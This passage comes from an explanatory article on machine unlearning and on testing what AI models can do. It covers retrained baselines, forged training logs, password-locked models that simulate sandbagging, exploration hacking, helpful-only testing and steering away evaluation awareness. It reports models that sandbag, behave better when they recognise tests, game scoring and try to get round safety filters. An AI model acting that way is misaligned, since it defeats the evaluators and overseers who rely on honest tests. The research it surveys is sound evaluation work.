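They take this as proof that the earlier failure to recover did not imply safety. This is convincing as a claim about what the classifiers can do, but it is less certain that the classifiers had kept knowledge of that class. The technique comes from research on recognising new classes from a handful of examples, and a good classifier may group pictures of cats together without ever having trained on cats. To know how much of the recovery came from retained knowledge, researchers would have to apply the same technique to a classifier that had never trained on the class.

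## Models trained without the material as a standard of comparison

Many researchers define removal by comparison with models that never trained on the material. By this definition, the chemistry assistant has forgotten a set of documents if it is now the model the developer would have produced by training without them.

### Exact unlearning and the spread of retrained models

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes exact from approximate unlearning. In exact unlearning, the developer deletes the unwanted data and trains a new model from scratch. Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights to approximate what retraining would have produced. One approximate method records how much each batch of data changed the weights during training, and later subtracts the changes made by batches that contained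 the unwanted data. This takes little compute but is incomplete, because the unwanted data also influenced every later update. Exact unlearning takes a lot of compute, though a developer can reduce the amount by splitting the data into ten parts, training a model on each and combining their answers. Deleting a document then requires retraining only one of the ten models.

Retraining doesn't give a single model to compare with, because training is random. The starting weights and the order of the data usually depend on a random number called the seed, and different seeds give different models. Many definitions therefore compare distributions:

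distribution of U(A(D), F) ≈ distribution of A(D without F),

where A is the training procedure, D the full data, F the data to forget and U the unlearning method. Suppose a developer trains the assistant with five seeds on each of three data sets and tests it on questions about one family of compounds. These invented accuracies, in per cent, show the problem:

| Training data | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Seed 5 | Mean |
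|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 71 | 68 | 74 | 70 | 72 | 71.0 |
| Without one document | 70 | 73 | 67 | 72 | 69 | 70.2 |
| Without the whole topic | 41 | 35 | 47 | 38 | 44 | 41.0 |

A developer who used only seed 2 would conclude that deleting the document raised accuracy by 5 points, and one who used only seed 3 would conclude that it lowered accuracy by 7. The means differ by 0.8 points, with a standard error of about 1.5, so there is no clear effect. The effect of deleting the whole topic would be clear from any one seed. But if an unlearned assistant scores 45 per cent, the developer can say only that this is within the range of the retrained models. Matching their accuracy also doesn't establish that its weights are like theirs, as the bilingual model that imitated an English-only one showed.

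Removing data can change the spread of the results as well as their average. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) trained many small networks to fit a curve through a set of points. Removing one point shifted the average prediction the most, while removing another shifted it only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. A developer who compared only averages would have missed most of the second point's influence.

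### The same weights from different data

Thudi and colleagues argue that nobody can verify unlearning by inspecting the weights, because different data sets can lead to the same weights. They compare this to building a Lego castle with bricks borrowed from friends. If two friends lent identical bricks and one wants a brick back, the builder can hand over an unused brick from the other friend and leave the castle alone, because it would look the same with either friend's brick in it.

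In training, the bricks correspond to updates. Each update averages the contributions of a batch of examples, and averages over large batches are all similar. If single-example updates have total variance σ², and a batch contains b independent examples, then

P(the batch update is at least ε from the mean) ≤ σ²/(bε²).

With σ² = 1, ε = 0.1 and b = 10,000, this probability is at most 1 per cent. Two independent batches are then both within 0.1 of the mean, and so within 0.2 of each other, at least 98 per cent of the time. Thudi and colleagues extend this to whole training runs, and show that with large enough batches a developer could almost always replace one data set with another that shares no examples with it. They also tested the replacement of a single image, using a small network that reads handwritten digits. To hide the use of the image, they sampled many batches without it and kept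 the one whose update came closest to the original update. With batches of 1,000 images, the resulting weights differed from the original weights by about 10⁻⁶.

A dishonest developer could use such substitutes to forge a training log that lists the real weights at each step next to batches that never contained the deleted document. The developer could then leave the model unchanged and claim to have retrained it without the document.

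Later work makes these forgeries look easier to catch. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured how much the result of a training step varies when someone honestly recomputes it. For the same kind of digit network, the differences were around 10⁻⁸ on the original type of graphics chip and 10⁻⁷ on another. At standard precision, when the forger had to replace a whole batch, the errors were at least 10,000 times the largest honest differences. Replacing a single example was sometimes much harder to detect. In one low-precision format, the error could be as small as the honest differences. But it varied greatly during training, and a forger has to replace the example every time it appears.

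In *The Measure of Deception*, Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) prove for several kinds of model that the examples that can imitate a given update are a tiny fraction of all possible examples. They infer that a forger would need strange data, which an auditor could spot. But rare examples need not look strange, and the digit forgeries used only ordinary images from the training set.

All of these checks need a training log. Someone who has only the deployed weights can't prove that a particular document was absent from training. If the law requires a developer to delete a person's data, an auditor therefore has to check the deletion process. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes cryptographic proofs for this.

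The argument is much weaker against claims about what a model stores. If the assistant's weights contain the steps for making a nerve agent, they do so regardless of which data set produced them, and a forged log doesn't change that. The proof also assumes that both data sets come from the same distribution, which is reasonable when a developer deletes one document among millions but not when the developer deletes everything on a topic. Nothing in the proof suggests that training without any chemistry would produce the weights of a chemistry assistant.

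### Leave-one-out retraining and influence functions

Researchers also use retrained models to ask which training data caused a behaviour. In leave-one-out retraining, the influence of an example z on some measurement m is

influence of z = m(model trained on everything) − m(model trained without z).

This takes a new training run for every example, which nobody can afford for a large model. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the result from the existing model:

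weights without z ≈ θ + (1/N) H⁻¹ g,

where θ stands for the current weights, N is the number of training examples, g is the gradient of the error on z, and H describes how sharply the average training error curves around θ.

A simple example is a "model" that is a single number, chosen to minimise the average of half its squared distance from 2, 4 and 9. The best choice is the mean, 5. Here H = 1 and the gradient for the example 9 is 5 − 9 = −4, so the estimate without that example is 5 − 4/3 ≈ 3.67. Retraining gives the mean of 2 and 4, which is 3. The estimate divides the gradient by N, while the exact answer divides it by N − 1, so the two would almost agree with a thousand numbers.

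Neural networks break the assumptions behind this estimate. Their training error usually has many low points, so a new run may end at a different one, and developers often stop training before reaching any of them. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) deleted 20 examples, one at a time, and compared the estimated changes in test error with those from two kinds of retraining. They also compared the estimates with the proximal Bregman response function, which describes how the model would change if its error on one example counted for less while its weights and its predictions on the training data stayed close to their current values. The table gives correlations with the influence estimates for networks that read handwritten digits.

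| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the current weights | Question about the existing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The networks retrained from scratch began with the original network's starting weights, so a different random start can't explain the poor match. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions answer the question about the existing model fairly accurately, and that earlier critics called them unreliable because the critics used the wrong standard of comparison. The agreement isn't perfect, and the correlation for LeNet fell to 0.52 when Bae and colleagues compared only how the two methods ranked the examples.

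*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) later used this reading to apply the technique to large language models, and *Steering by Influence* (2026) still relies on it. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) separate the two questions in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*. Retraining is the right test of how much an example *contributed* to a model during training, but someone who has only downloaded the weights can also investigate how *sensitive* the finished model is to the example. They propose training the finished model a little further, once with all the data and once without the example, and averaging the difference in output over several runs. Subtracting one result from the other removes the effect of the extra training itself.

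Influence functions did less well by this standard than Bae and colleagues' figures might suggest. The match between influence functions and further training was stable, but it was never as close as the best match from simpler methods based on gradients alone. The simpler methods' match got worse as the further training went on.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues partly restore the link between influence functions and retraining by proving that, under certain assumptions, influence functions approximate how removing an example shifts the whole distribution of retrained models. If those assumptions hold, the scores are evidence about what retraining tends to produce, though not about the result of any one run. The scores can still be noisy in practice. *f-INE* (2025) found that influence functions and two other common methods gave inconsistent scores when only the order of the training data changed.

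Even a perfect estimate of the leave-one-out effect can fail to show where a model learned something. *Under the Influence* (2026) notes that leave-one-out effects tend to miss what groups of examples do together. If two documents give the same boiling point, each may have an influence of zero because the model can still learn it from the other, so researchers have to remove both to see their effect.

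### Filtering a whole topic before training

Removing a whole topic avoids much of this difficulty, because the effect can be far larger than the noise between seeds. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on unfiltered text and others on text without material related to biological threats. Their strong filter had three steps:

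1. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 papers in the WMDP biology forget set.
2. The filter removed every document that contained at least two of these terms. This was 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main training phase and 9.36 per cent in a shorter final phase.
3. The filtered models repeated a little of the remaining text, so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens.

A weaker version of the filter used a second classifier in the final phase to let harmless documents back in, and removed 4.96 per cent of that phase's documents. The unfiltered model answered about half of the WMDP biology questions correctly. The filtered models did much worse on these questions but about as well on unrelated tests. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added after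 training could resist.

This is good evidence that the documents gave the unfiltered model its knowledge, since the models shared an architecture and a training recipe. It doesn't show that the dangerous passages alone did so. The strong filter removed any document with two listed terms, and O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much, so the filtered models also lost a good deal of ordinary biology. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when the prompt supplied it, as a search tool might, even without having learned it in training.

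### Harder to teach than a model that never learned

Glarou and Jaggi (2026) show in *DETER* that a developer can make a model harder to teach the removed material than a model trained without it, even if the latter defines complete removal. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters. Their filter removed the most strongly medical documents, up to 20 per cent of all tokens. For the DETER models, they also interrupted the filtered training every 50 steps for one step that increased the prediction error on some of the removed documents.

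The researchers then fine-tuned each model on PubMed, a collection of medical research papers. They counted how many tokens each model needed before it could predict this kind of text as well as a model trained on unfiltered data could before any fine-tuning.

| Training method | Tokens needed, 113 million parameters | Tokens needed, 1.03 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 130,000 | 100,000 |
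| Hiding medical words within documents | 160,000 | 230,000 |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 170,000 | 150,000 |
| Filtering documents, with DETER | 390,000 | 2,090,000 |

At the largest size, DETER needed just over 20 times as many tokens as filtering alone, which is still only about 0.01 per cent of the tokens in the model's original training. The figures are averages over three fine-tuning runs and don't account for differences between seeds in the original training. Glarou and Jaggi also used a weaker setting for the largest model, so the growth with size may not be due to size alone.

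A DETER model can't contain less of the removed documents than a model that never saw them, so its extra resistance to relearning must come from something the suppression added or damaged. If a developer finds that an unlearned assistant relearns more slowly than a retrained one, this doesn't mean that unlearning removed more than retraining could.

The first row of the table also bears on the claim that knowledge which "came back quickly" must have been there all along. The filtered billion-parameter model reached the unfiltered model's level after only 100,000 tokens, although it had never trained on the removed documents. O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood 300 million tokens, but the two teams measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their vocabulary and style, which may take few examples, while WMDP tests knowledge of particular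 facts. Glarou and Jaggi's filter also left some medical text in the training data.

Their filtered model also shows how hard it is to remove one subject without affecting others. Its error on the correct answer was 1.27 higher than the unfiltered model's on medical questions, 0.44 higher on biology questions, which the team wanted to leave unaffected, and only 0.03 higher on general questions.

### Relearning against a retrained control

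Mandal and Gottwald (2025), in *UNO*, ran a relearning test with the control that most such tests lack. They worked with image generators. One had to forget the digit 1 in a collection of handwritten digits called MNIST, and the other had to forget male faces in CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities. They gave each unlearned generator 50 training steps on 20 forgotten images and did the same to a generator trained from scratch on the retained images alone. The score was

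relearning = rise in forgotten images from the unlearned model / rise from the retrained model,

so a perfectly unlearned model should score about 1.

The paper's own method, UNO, scored 0.27 on the digits and 1.36 on the faces. The other methods scored between 0 and 0.32 on the digits and between 1.33 and 1.53 on the faces. The data set seems to have mattered more than the method. Each score comes from one run and 128 generated images, so small differences between methods mean little.

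The result for faces is easier to interpret. The unlearned generators recovered faster than one that had never trained on male faces, which suggests that they had kept something useful, although the test doesn't show whether it was specific faces or general features. Mandal and Gottwald take the slower relearning of digits as a sign that unlearning succeeded. But a score of 0.27 is far from 1, so these generators weren't behaving like the retrained one either. They may have lost the digit and become resistant to learning it, as DETER models do with medicine, or they may have kept it while something strongly impedes its recovery. A damaged generator would also relearn slowly, and gradient ascent, the method that scored 0, had left the generator unable to produce recognisable digits.

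### From a filtered model to a deployed one

Suppose the deployed chemistry assistant answers 70 per cent of a set of questions about nerve agents, and models trained by the same recipe without the relevant documents average 30 per cent over several seeds. The developer can conclude that, with this recipe, the documents add about 40 points. Because the deployed assistant was trained by the same recipe, the documents are very likely the source of most of its knowledge of nerve agents. The comparison doesn't show which weights hold that knowledge or which parts of it the assistant uses for a given answer.

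If the filtered models also averaged 70 per cent, that would be strong evidence that a model doesn't need the documents to reach that score, but the deployed assistant might still have learned its answers from them.

A filtered model, trained without the documents, provides the scores that complete removal should produce, both before and after fine-tuning. To check whether unlearning worked on the deployed assistant, the developer has to run the same tests on it. If its scores differ from the filtered models' scores by more than those differ from one another, the assistant isn't equivalent to a model trained without the documents. Smaller differences don't establish equivalence, because another test might still reveal a larger one.

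A developer could avoid the comparison by deploying the filtered model itself, but would have to decide before training which knowledge to keep out of the model.

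## Fine-tuning as a test of what a model can do

Before a developer releases the chemistry assistant, evaluators want to know how much it could help someone who is trying to make a weapon. Its ordinary answers don't reliably show this, because it may refuse, misunderstand the request or answer carelessly. So the evaluators try to get the best performance they can out of it, which they call elicitation. They may write better prompts, or fine-tune a copy and test that. Relearning tests also use fine-tuning, but to check whether unlearning worked, while elicitation can be used on any model to find out how good it is at a task.

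### Three claims about ability

Saying that the assistant "can" plan a synthesis may mean that it does so when asked, that it could with a better prompt, or that it could after some further training. Suppose it succeeds on 20 per cent of plainly worded requests and on 45 per cent with the best prompt anyone has found, and that a copy fine-tuned on 200 solved problems succeeds on 70 per cent.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) say that a model *exhibits* a capability if it gives good answers to a representative set of inputs. It *possesses* the capability if some reasonable prompt makes the model exhibit it. A prompt is reasonable if it doesn't itself supply the skill. For translating French words, a reasonable prompt could tell the model to imitate a professional translator but couldn't include a French–English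 dictionary. A capability is *hidden* from evaluators if the model possesses it but they don't know which prompt brings it out. By these definitions, a model doesn't possess an ability that appears only after fine-tuning.

The copy's 70 per cent score is direct evidence only of what the assistant can do after that training. If the 200 problems were too few, or too unlike the test, to have taught the skill, the score also suggests that a better prompt might exist. The assistant still scores 20 per cent when asked plainly.

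The best prompt can't score lower than a plain question, because the plain question is one of the available prompts. Fine-tuning, however, may produce a higher score than the best prompt because the training taught the model something new, or a lower one because the training was badly chosen. Evaluators therefore need to report how much training they did and what it contained. Almost any model can do almost any task after enough fine-tuning, so a useful result includes details that others can check, such as "scored 70 per cent after training on 200 solved problems about harmless compounds".

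### Password-locked models

When a fine-tuned copy does badly, the ability may be absent or the training may have missed it. To test the method itself, Greenblatt and colleagues built models with abilities they knew were there, in four steps:

1. Train a model with 7 billion parameters to do a task well.
2. Train a much weaker model to imitate its answers, which it does poorly.
3. Train the stronger model to give good answers when the prompt contains a password, and to imitate the weaker model's answers when it doesn't.
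4. Try to recover the good answers without using the password.

The score with the password shows how well the locked model can do, so it is a ceiling for step 4. Without the password, the model behaves as if it were sandbagging (scoring lower on a test than it could).

| Task | Problems in the data set | Demonstrations needed to recover most of what training could recover | Best result compared with the ceiling |
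|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | Often one | Close |
| Mathematics | 12,500 | Often one | Close |
| Explaining errors in code | 3,726 | A few | Well below |
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 15,439 | A few hundred | Close |

Except on multiple-choice questions, training on 512 demonstrations was not much better than training on four. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that multiple choice differs because a single letter contains less information than a full answer and is easier to memorise. One solved programming problem can hardly teach a model to program, so even without the password, a recovery that fast would be good evidence that the model already had the skill.

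The ability also came back on problems unlike the demonstrations. Training on one branch of mathematics unlocked the others, and training on code helped restore mathematics in a model locked on both, even when the two had different passwords. But demonstrations from domains that weren't locked were not very effective. So if the chemistry assistant underperformed only on questions about nerve agents, evaluators who trained it on harmless compounds might not recover the ability.

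Some attempts to recover a hidden ability failed, mostly because the training examples were worse than what the model could already do. The models that explained errors in code had learned through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's better answers, and their explanations had become better than the reference ones. Training on the reference explanations never brought them back to the ceiling, but training on the strong model's own answers did. Demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model, raised the locked models above Llama 7B's own level but often left them far below the ceiling, no matter how many were used. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which relied on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model.

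Evaluators who can recognise a good answer but not write one can let the locked model produce answers and reward the correct ones. In one version, the model produced 640 answers in each of 50 rounds and was trained on the best 64 from each round. This recovered most of the hidden ability in code and in explaining errors, but only when the locked model's ordinary answers were good enough to start from. It worked poorly in mathematics, where the weak model was very bad. If one answer in 100 is right, a round of 640 yields about six to reward, but if one in 100,000 is right, all 32,000 attempts have only about a 27 per cent chance of producing at least one correct answer.

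### Why a trained lock may come off easily

These results could make fine-tuning look more reliable than it is, because Greenblatt and colleagues added the locks by fine-tuning, and earlier research had found that fine-tuning often makes shallow changes that are easy to undo. Consistent with this, training the locked models on the weak model's answers, which they had already been trained to give, slightly *raised* accuracy on two of the four tasks.

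Greenblatt and colleagues tested how much the method of locking matters by training small models to apply sequences of simple functions to lists of four numbers. Some models learned the functions first and acquired the lock through fine-tuning, while others trained with the lock from the beginning. Those trained with the lock from the beginning needed two to four times as much data to unlock, though the total was still small. The models had 18 million parameters, so the ratio may be different for large ones.

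A natural failure could also be harder to reverse. A password lock is a simple rule, while a model might fail to use a skill for reasons that depend on the context in complicated ways. The locked models had also been trained specifically on the task the researchers were trying to unlock, which probably made the good answers easier to recover. The weak model had learned by imitating the strong one, so its answers were sometimes right, and reinforcement learning could reward those. A model that had never connected its chemistry knowledge with a certain kind of request might not produce even one useful attempt. The study also doesn't cover developers who deliberately make a model resistant to fine-tuning.

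### The Elicitation Game and a threshold

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and others, 2025) compared several methods of eliciting hidden abilities from models. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports that in this comparison, prompting and fine-tuning could bring out the abilities but steering could not, though only fine-tuning worked for writing code.

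Le and colleagues revisited the result for steering. Instead of adding a fixed amount of a direction v to the internal state h, their method, grafting, sets the state's position along v to a chosen value t:

h_new = h − (h·v)v + tv.

They found v from the difference between a model's average states with and without the password, and set t to the average position with the password. The same value goes in for every question, so the edit can't supply the answers to particular questions. They measured

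recovery = 100% × (score after the edit − locked score) / (score with the password − locked score).

The tests covered eleven locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and mainly used grade-school science questions. Grafting at five layers recovered 94 to 101 per cent of the gap, and fine-tuning recovered 90 to 103 per cent. Random noise recovered at most 3 per cent. Setting the position to zero, a common way of removing a direction, recovered between 6 and 101 per cent.

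The locks worked like a switch with a threshold, which explains this variation. In one model the locked state sat at −28 along v and the unlocked state at +68. As Le and colleagues moved the state from one to the other, accuracy stayed low past the halfway point, then rose steeply at about +31, around 61 per cent of the way. The model stays locked at zero, which is only 29 per cent of the way, and adding 40 to the locked state only brings it to +12, which is still below the threshold. Le and colleagues think this is why additive steering failed in the earlier work, although their eleven-model comparison doesn't include it.

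A steering experiment can fail because the edit stopped short of the threshold, and an evaluator might wrongly conclude that the model lacks the ability. Grafting avoids this mistake only if the evaluator knows where the unlocked state lies, and in these experiments Le and colleagues used the password to find it. When they worked out the target without any password, grafting recovered only about 28 per cent of the gap on a test of hazardous knowledge. Greenblatt and colleagues' fine-tuning never used the password, so although the two methods' scores match, grafting requires the evaluator to know more in advance.

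The results also varied more outside the eleven models. On the password-locked models that Hofstätter and colleagues released, grafting recovered 99 and 94 per cent for two Mistral models but 44 per cent for a Gemma model. For code, it recovered 92 to 105 per cent in three models specialised in programming and 39 per cent in a general one.

Le and colleagues then added circuit-breaking to a locked model, a defence that trains the model to divert its internal states whenever the password is absent. The model still answered well with the password, so it had kept the ability. No method they tried, including fine-tuning, recovered more than 19 per cent of the gap, and grafting made the model's score slightly worse. More training might have succeeded, but the result shows that a fine-tuned copy can fail a test even when the original has the ability.

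### From a low score to a limit on risk

Any test score is a lower limit on what a model could do with the best possible help, because someone may find a better method later. Evaluators who call a model safe after a low score rely on an upper limit on how dangerous the model will be in one particular deployment. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* examines what it takes to establish that upper limit.

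Some of the danger comes from people who try hard to misuse the model, and testers can stand in for them. If 100 full-time testers can't get a usable synthesis route out of the assistant, a lone attacker who has read the same research will probably fail too. This comparison rests mainly on skill and labour, and it holds only while the methods available to attackers stay the same. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can repeat the tests as methods improve. If the weights are released publicly, the testers would have to match the efforts of everyone who works on AI.

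The model might also perform better in real use than it did in the tests, for example because it was sandbagging. To rule this out by fine-tuning, evaluators need an argument with several premises:

1. If the original underperforms on the test questions, it also underperforms on the training questions.
2. The training scores underperformance as worse than full effort.
3. Wherever the training does so, it removes the underperformance.
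4. The test is no harder than the steps that someone would need to cause real harm.
5. So if the fine-tuned copy does badly on the test, the original will not reach a dangerous level in this deployment.

The premise that training questions match test questions can fail because dangerous tasks are scarce. Suppose evaluators have ten, train on five chosen at random and test on the rest. If the model sandbags on only one of the ten, there is an even chance that this task lands in the test half, where training may never affect the model's performance on it. Training on all ten would teach the skill the evaluators meant to measure. Redwood Research warns that a model trained on human demonstrations may recognise text it didn't write, imitate it faithfully during training, and still underperform when it writes its own answers. Mixing human and model-written passages irregularly might prevent this.

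Human demonstrations are also a weak training signal if the model's best strategy differs from what humans do. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human experts did. A model trained to work as the humans did might get worse, and evaluators would then underestimate what it can do. Reinforcement learning doesn't need demonstrations, but graders must be able to tell a strong answer from a deliberately mediocre one.

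Even a good training signal may not remove sandbagging. A model that sandbags on one task in a thousand loses very little during training, so the habit can survive. In reinforcement learning, a model could also avoid promising strategies so that training never rewards them, which researchers call exploration hacking. Redwood Research thinks overseers could often counter this by telling the model which strategy to try and checking that it does. However, sandbagging may be easy to train away, because "don't sandbag" is a simple change, much like "don't refuse", and a few examples are often enough to remove refusals.

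Password-locked models let researchers test whether training removes underperformance. Most of Greenblatt and colleagues' results suggest that it does, but the circuit-broken model is a counterexample. In tests of this kind, researchers can confirm full recovery only if they have already seen what the model's full performance looks like.

### Chess in two formats

Fine-tuning can fail to reveal an ability even when nobody has hidden it. Chapman (2024), in *When fine-tuning fails to elicit GPT-3.5's chess abilities*, asked GPT-3.5, an OpenAI chat model, for the next move in several thousand chess games. Some prompts gave the game so far as a single block of standard notation. Others presented the same moves as a conversation, with one side's as the user's messages and the other side's as the model's replies.

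Before fine-tuning, about 5 to 25 per cent of the answers were illegal moves, depending on the prompt. Chapman then fine-tuned a separate copy for each prompt, using good moves chosen from several attempts. The copies given the game as a block played very similarly, regardless of the rest of the prompt. The copies given it as a conversation still made clearly more illegal moves and played less alike. They also matched the fine-tuned block copies' moves less often than a model without fine-tuning did when given the game as a block. All the fine-tuned copies made illegal moves more often than a sister model that continues text instead of chatting, whose rate was at most about 0.25 per cent.

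An evaluator who tried only the conversational format would have underestimated how well GPT-3.5 can play chess. Switching to chess notation improved its play more than fine-tuning in the conversational format did. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and chess notation was probably so common in its training data that any other format put it at an unusual disadvantage.

Fabien Roger, who worked on the password-locked models, commented that Chapman might not have trained enough. In that earlier work, too few passes through the data or a poor learning rate had made fine-tuning look much weaker than it was. Roger also asked whether Chapman had repeated each training run, since results can vary by chance, and suspected that OpenAI's fine-tuning service changes models only lightly. These are good reasons to think that better fine-tuning might close the gap. But a low score after fine-tuning still can't be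 treated as an upper limit on what the model can do, because an evaluator usually can't tell whether the training was adequate.

### Helpful-only models and snapshots

Fine-tuning a separate copy for every dangerous task is expensive, and developers seem to do it rarely. *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, an essay by a former OpenAI employee from around 2025, reports that only OpenAI had committed to testing such copies, and that there was limited evidence it was doing so. It is cheaper to test one helpful-only model, a version trained to comply without refusing, on many dangerous tasks. Developers also test snapshots, copies saved at different points in training. They use these tests to draw conclusions about the model they release.

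Redwood Research's argument for helpful-only testing is narrower than the one for task-specific fine-tuning. Evaluators list the reasons a model might underperform, such as reluctance to do harm. Training for helpfulness should remove any that affect many kinds of requests, provided that the training includes some dangerous requests. It may not remove sandbagging aimed at a few important tests, so evaluators need separate evidence that this isn't happening. They might check whether scores fall below the trend set by earlier models, or whether a model fails easy questions while answering hard ones. Redwood Research also thought that models at the time were barely capable of reasoning their way to such a strategy, an assumption that is much less safe for the models of late 2026.

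Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) is an example of this practice. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic ran automated tests on several snapshots and a helpful-only version, and reported the highest score on each test as an estimate of the most the model can do. The model scored 0.59 on a set of illustrated virology questions, where human experts averaged 0.221. It scored 0.802 and 0.872 on two long planning tasks, where Anthropic considers 0.80 notable.

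Taking the highest score is sensible when the aim is an upper limit, because the result would not fall if one snapshot had temporarily lost a skill or the final version refused half of the questions. But another part of the same assessment uses an early snapshot's poor results as evidence of lower capability. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 is less capable than Claude Mythos 5, an earlier model, at the kind of work involved in designing new biological weapons, although the two had similar automated scores. Some of the evidence came from an experiment that gave a model 24 hours and $10,000 to plan the design of 30 proteins. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. The early snapshot of Opus 5 delivered 17 in one attempt and none in the other, after getting stuck checking its own work.

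An early snapshot's failure doesn't show the limit of what the finished model can do, because later training or a better prompt might have stopped the endless checking. Anthropic says it has not run these experiments at scale, and there were only two attempts. The result is some evidence about how useful the released model will be in practice, but much weaker evidence about what it could do for a user who worked around the problem.

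### "Cannot" and "will not"

Anthropic also tested whether Opus 5 could run an online influence campaign by itself. The helpful-only version tried and fell well short of the ability needed, which is evidence that the released model cannot run such a campaign. The fully trained model refused the tasks, and those refusals are evidence that it will not run one. Anthropic again used a helpful-only version in its influence-campaign test for the later Claude Mythos 5.1.

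The inference from a helpful-only model to the released one is stronger for "cannot" because the two models stand in a known order. If refusals are the main difference between them, then

score of the released model ≤ score of the helpful-only model,

and a low score on the right means a low score on the left. The order could break down if training for helpfulness damaged the skill, if the released model had extra training that taught it, or if the helpful-only version was sandbagging. Anthropic looked for sandbagging in 850 records of dangerous-capability tests, 500 of them from a helpful-only snapshot. An automated grader flagged 18 as even slightly suspicious, and in 16 of those the model had found a way to game the scoring and decided against it. Anthropic saw no sign of sandbagging that would have affected the results, though a review of what a model wrote can't rule out a strategy that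 it never wrote down.

No similar ordering exists for what a model will not do, because training for helpfulness removes refusals. A snapshot with its refusals intact is better evidence of what the final model will refuse, but further training can make a model more or less willing, so the highest and lowest scores across snapshots do not bound the final model's behaviour.

Claims about what a model will not do also have to cover rare events. While monitoring its own staff's use of Opus 5, Anthropic caught the model trying to get round safety filters or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the responses it checked. At a rate of 0.01 per cent, a test of 1,000 responses would contain no cases about nine times in ten, but a million responses would contain about 100. Rarity is less of a problem when testing for an ability, because testers can ask for it directly and try again after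 a failure.

The UK AI Security Institute tested whether a pre-release snapshot of Opus 5 would sabotage safety research. It found no sabotage when it gave the model the work from the start. However, it warned that it could not be confident the model would behave as well in real use, partly because the model may have recognised the tests.

### Choosing a snapshot by its scores

Evidence from snapshots gets weaker if a developer uses the same tests to decide which snapshot to release. Suppose ten snapshots of the chemistry assistant all give a harmful answer to 5 per cent of dangerous requests. The developer tries 100 requests on each and picks the one with the fewest harmful answers. By chance alone, the chosen snapshot will typically have given about two, so the developer would report a rate of 2 per cent for a model whose true rate is 5 per cent.

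Choosing the highest score also introduces an error, but when measuring abilities, overestimating the model slightly does little harm because the aim is to avoid underestimating it. If ten snapshots each have a 50% chance of answering each of 100 virology questions correctly, the best will score about 58, so treating 58 as the ceiling overestimates the model slightly.

A developer can correct for luck by testing the chosen snapshot again on new requests. Real differences in how snapshots respond to tests are harder to correct for. Suppose snapshot A gives harmful answers to 4 per cent of dangerous requests, both in tests and in use. Snapshot B gives them to 6 per cent in use, but it recognises half of the test requests as tests and gives no harmful answers to those, so it scores 3 per cent. The developer would choose B, and retesting it on new requests of the same kind would support that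 choice.

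## Steering away test awareness to predict behaviour in use

Suppose the chemistry assistant refuses all 100 requests for a nerve agent in a safety test. The developer wants to conclude that it would also refuse a real customer, which is a disposition claim. But if the assistant recognises that it is being tested, it may refuse partly for that reason. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, may be explicit in the model's reasoning or present only in its internal states.

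Apollo Research, an outside organisation, tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and could not rule out that the model's low deception rates were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness" (Fortune, 2025). Apollo saw so much evaluation awareness in early versions of the later Claude Opus 4.6 that it doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments (*Where we are on evaluation awareness*).

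Counting how often a model mentions being tested is a poor way to measure its test awareness. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested without prompting in only 2.3 per cent of cases, compared with 11.0 per cent for Opus 4.5.

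Some developers therefore suppress test awareness inside the model during a test and check whether its behaviour gets worse. Steering changes the model, but they hope it makes the model behave more as it will when customers use it.

### Finding the direction and removing it

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety report that came with the model, describes two ways of finding a direction for test awareness. The simpler one uses a pair of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". The researchers run the model on both and subtract one internal state from the other:

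v = h(fictional) − h(real).

During a test, they then subtract αv from the state at every token. Anthropic made four directions like this, two of them by contrasting a prompt about testing with one that didn't mention it.

The other ten directions were features from a sparse autoencoder, which researchers label by looking at the text that activates them. Four had become more active on misconduct tests during training, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "rationalism and AI safety". The team found the remaining six less systematically, for example by checking which features were active when the model said it was being tested.

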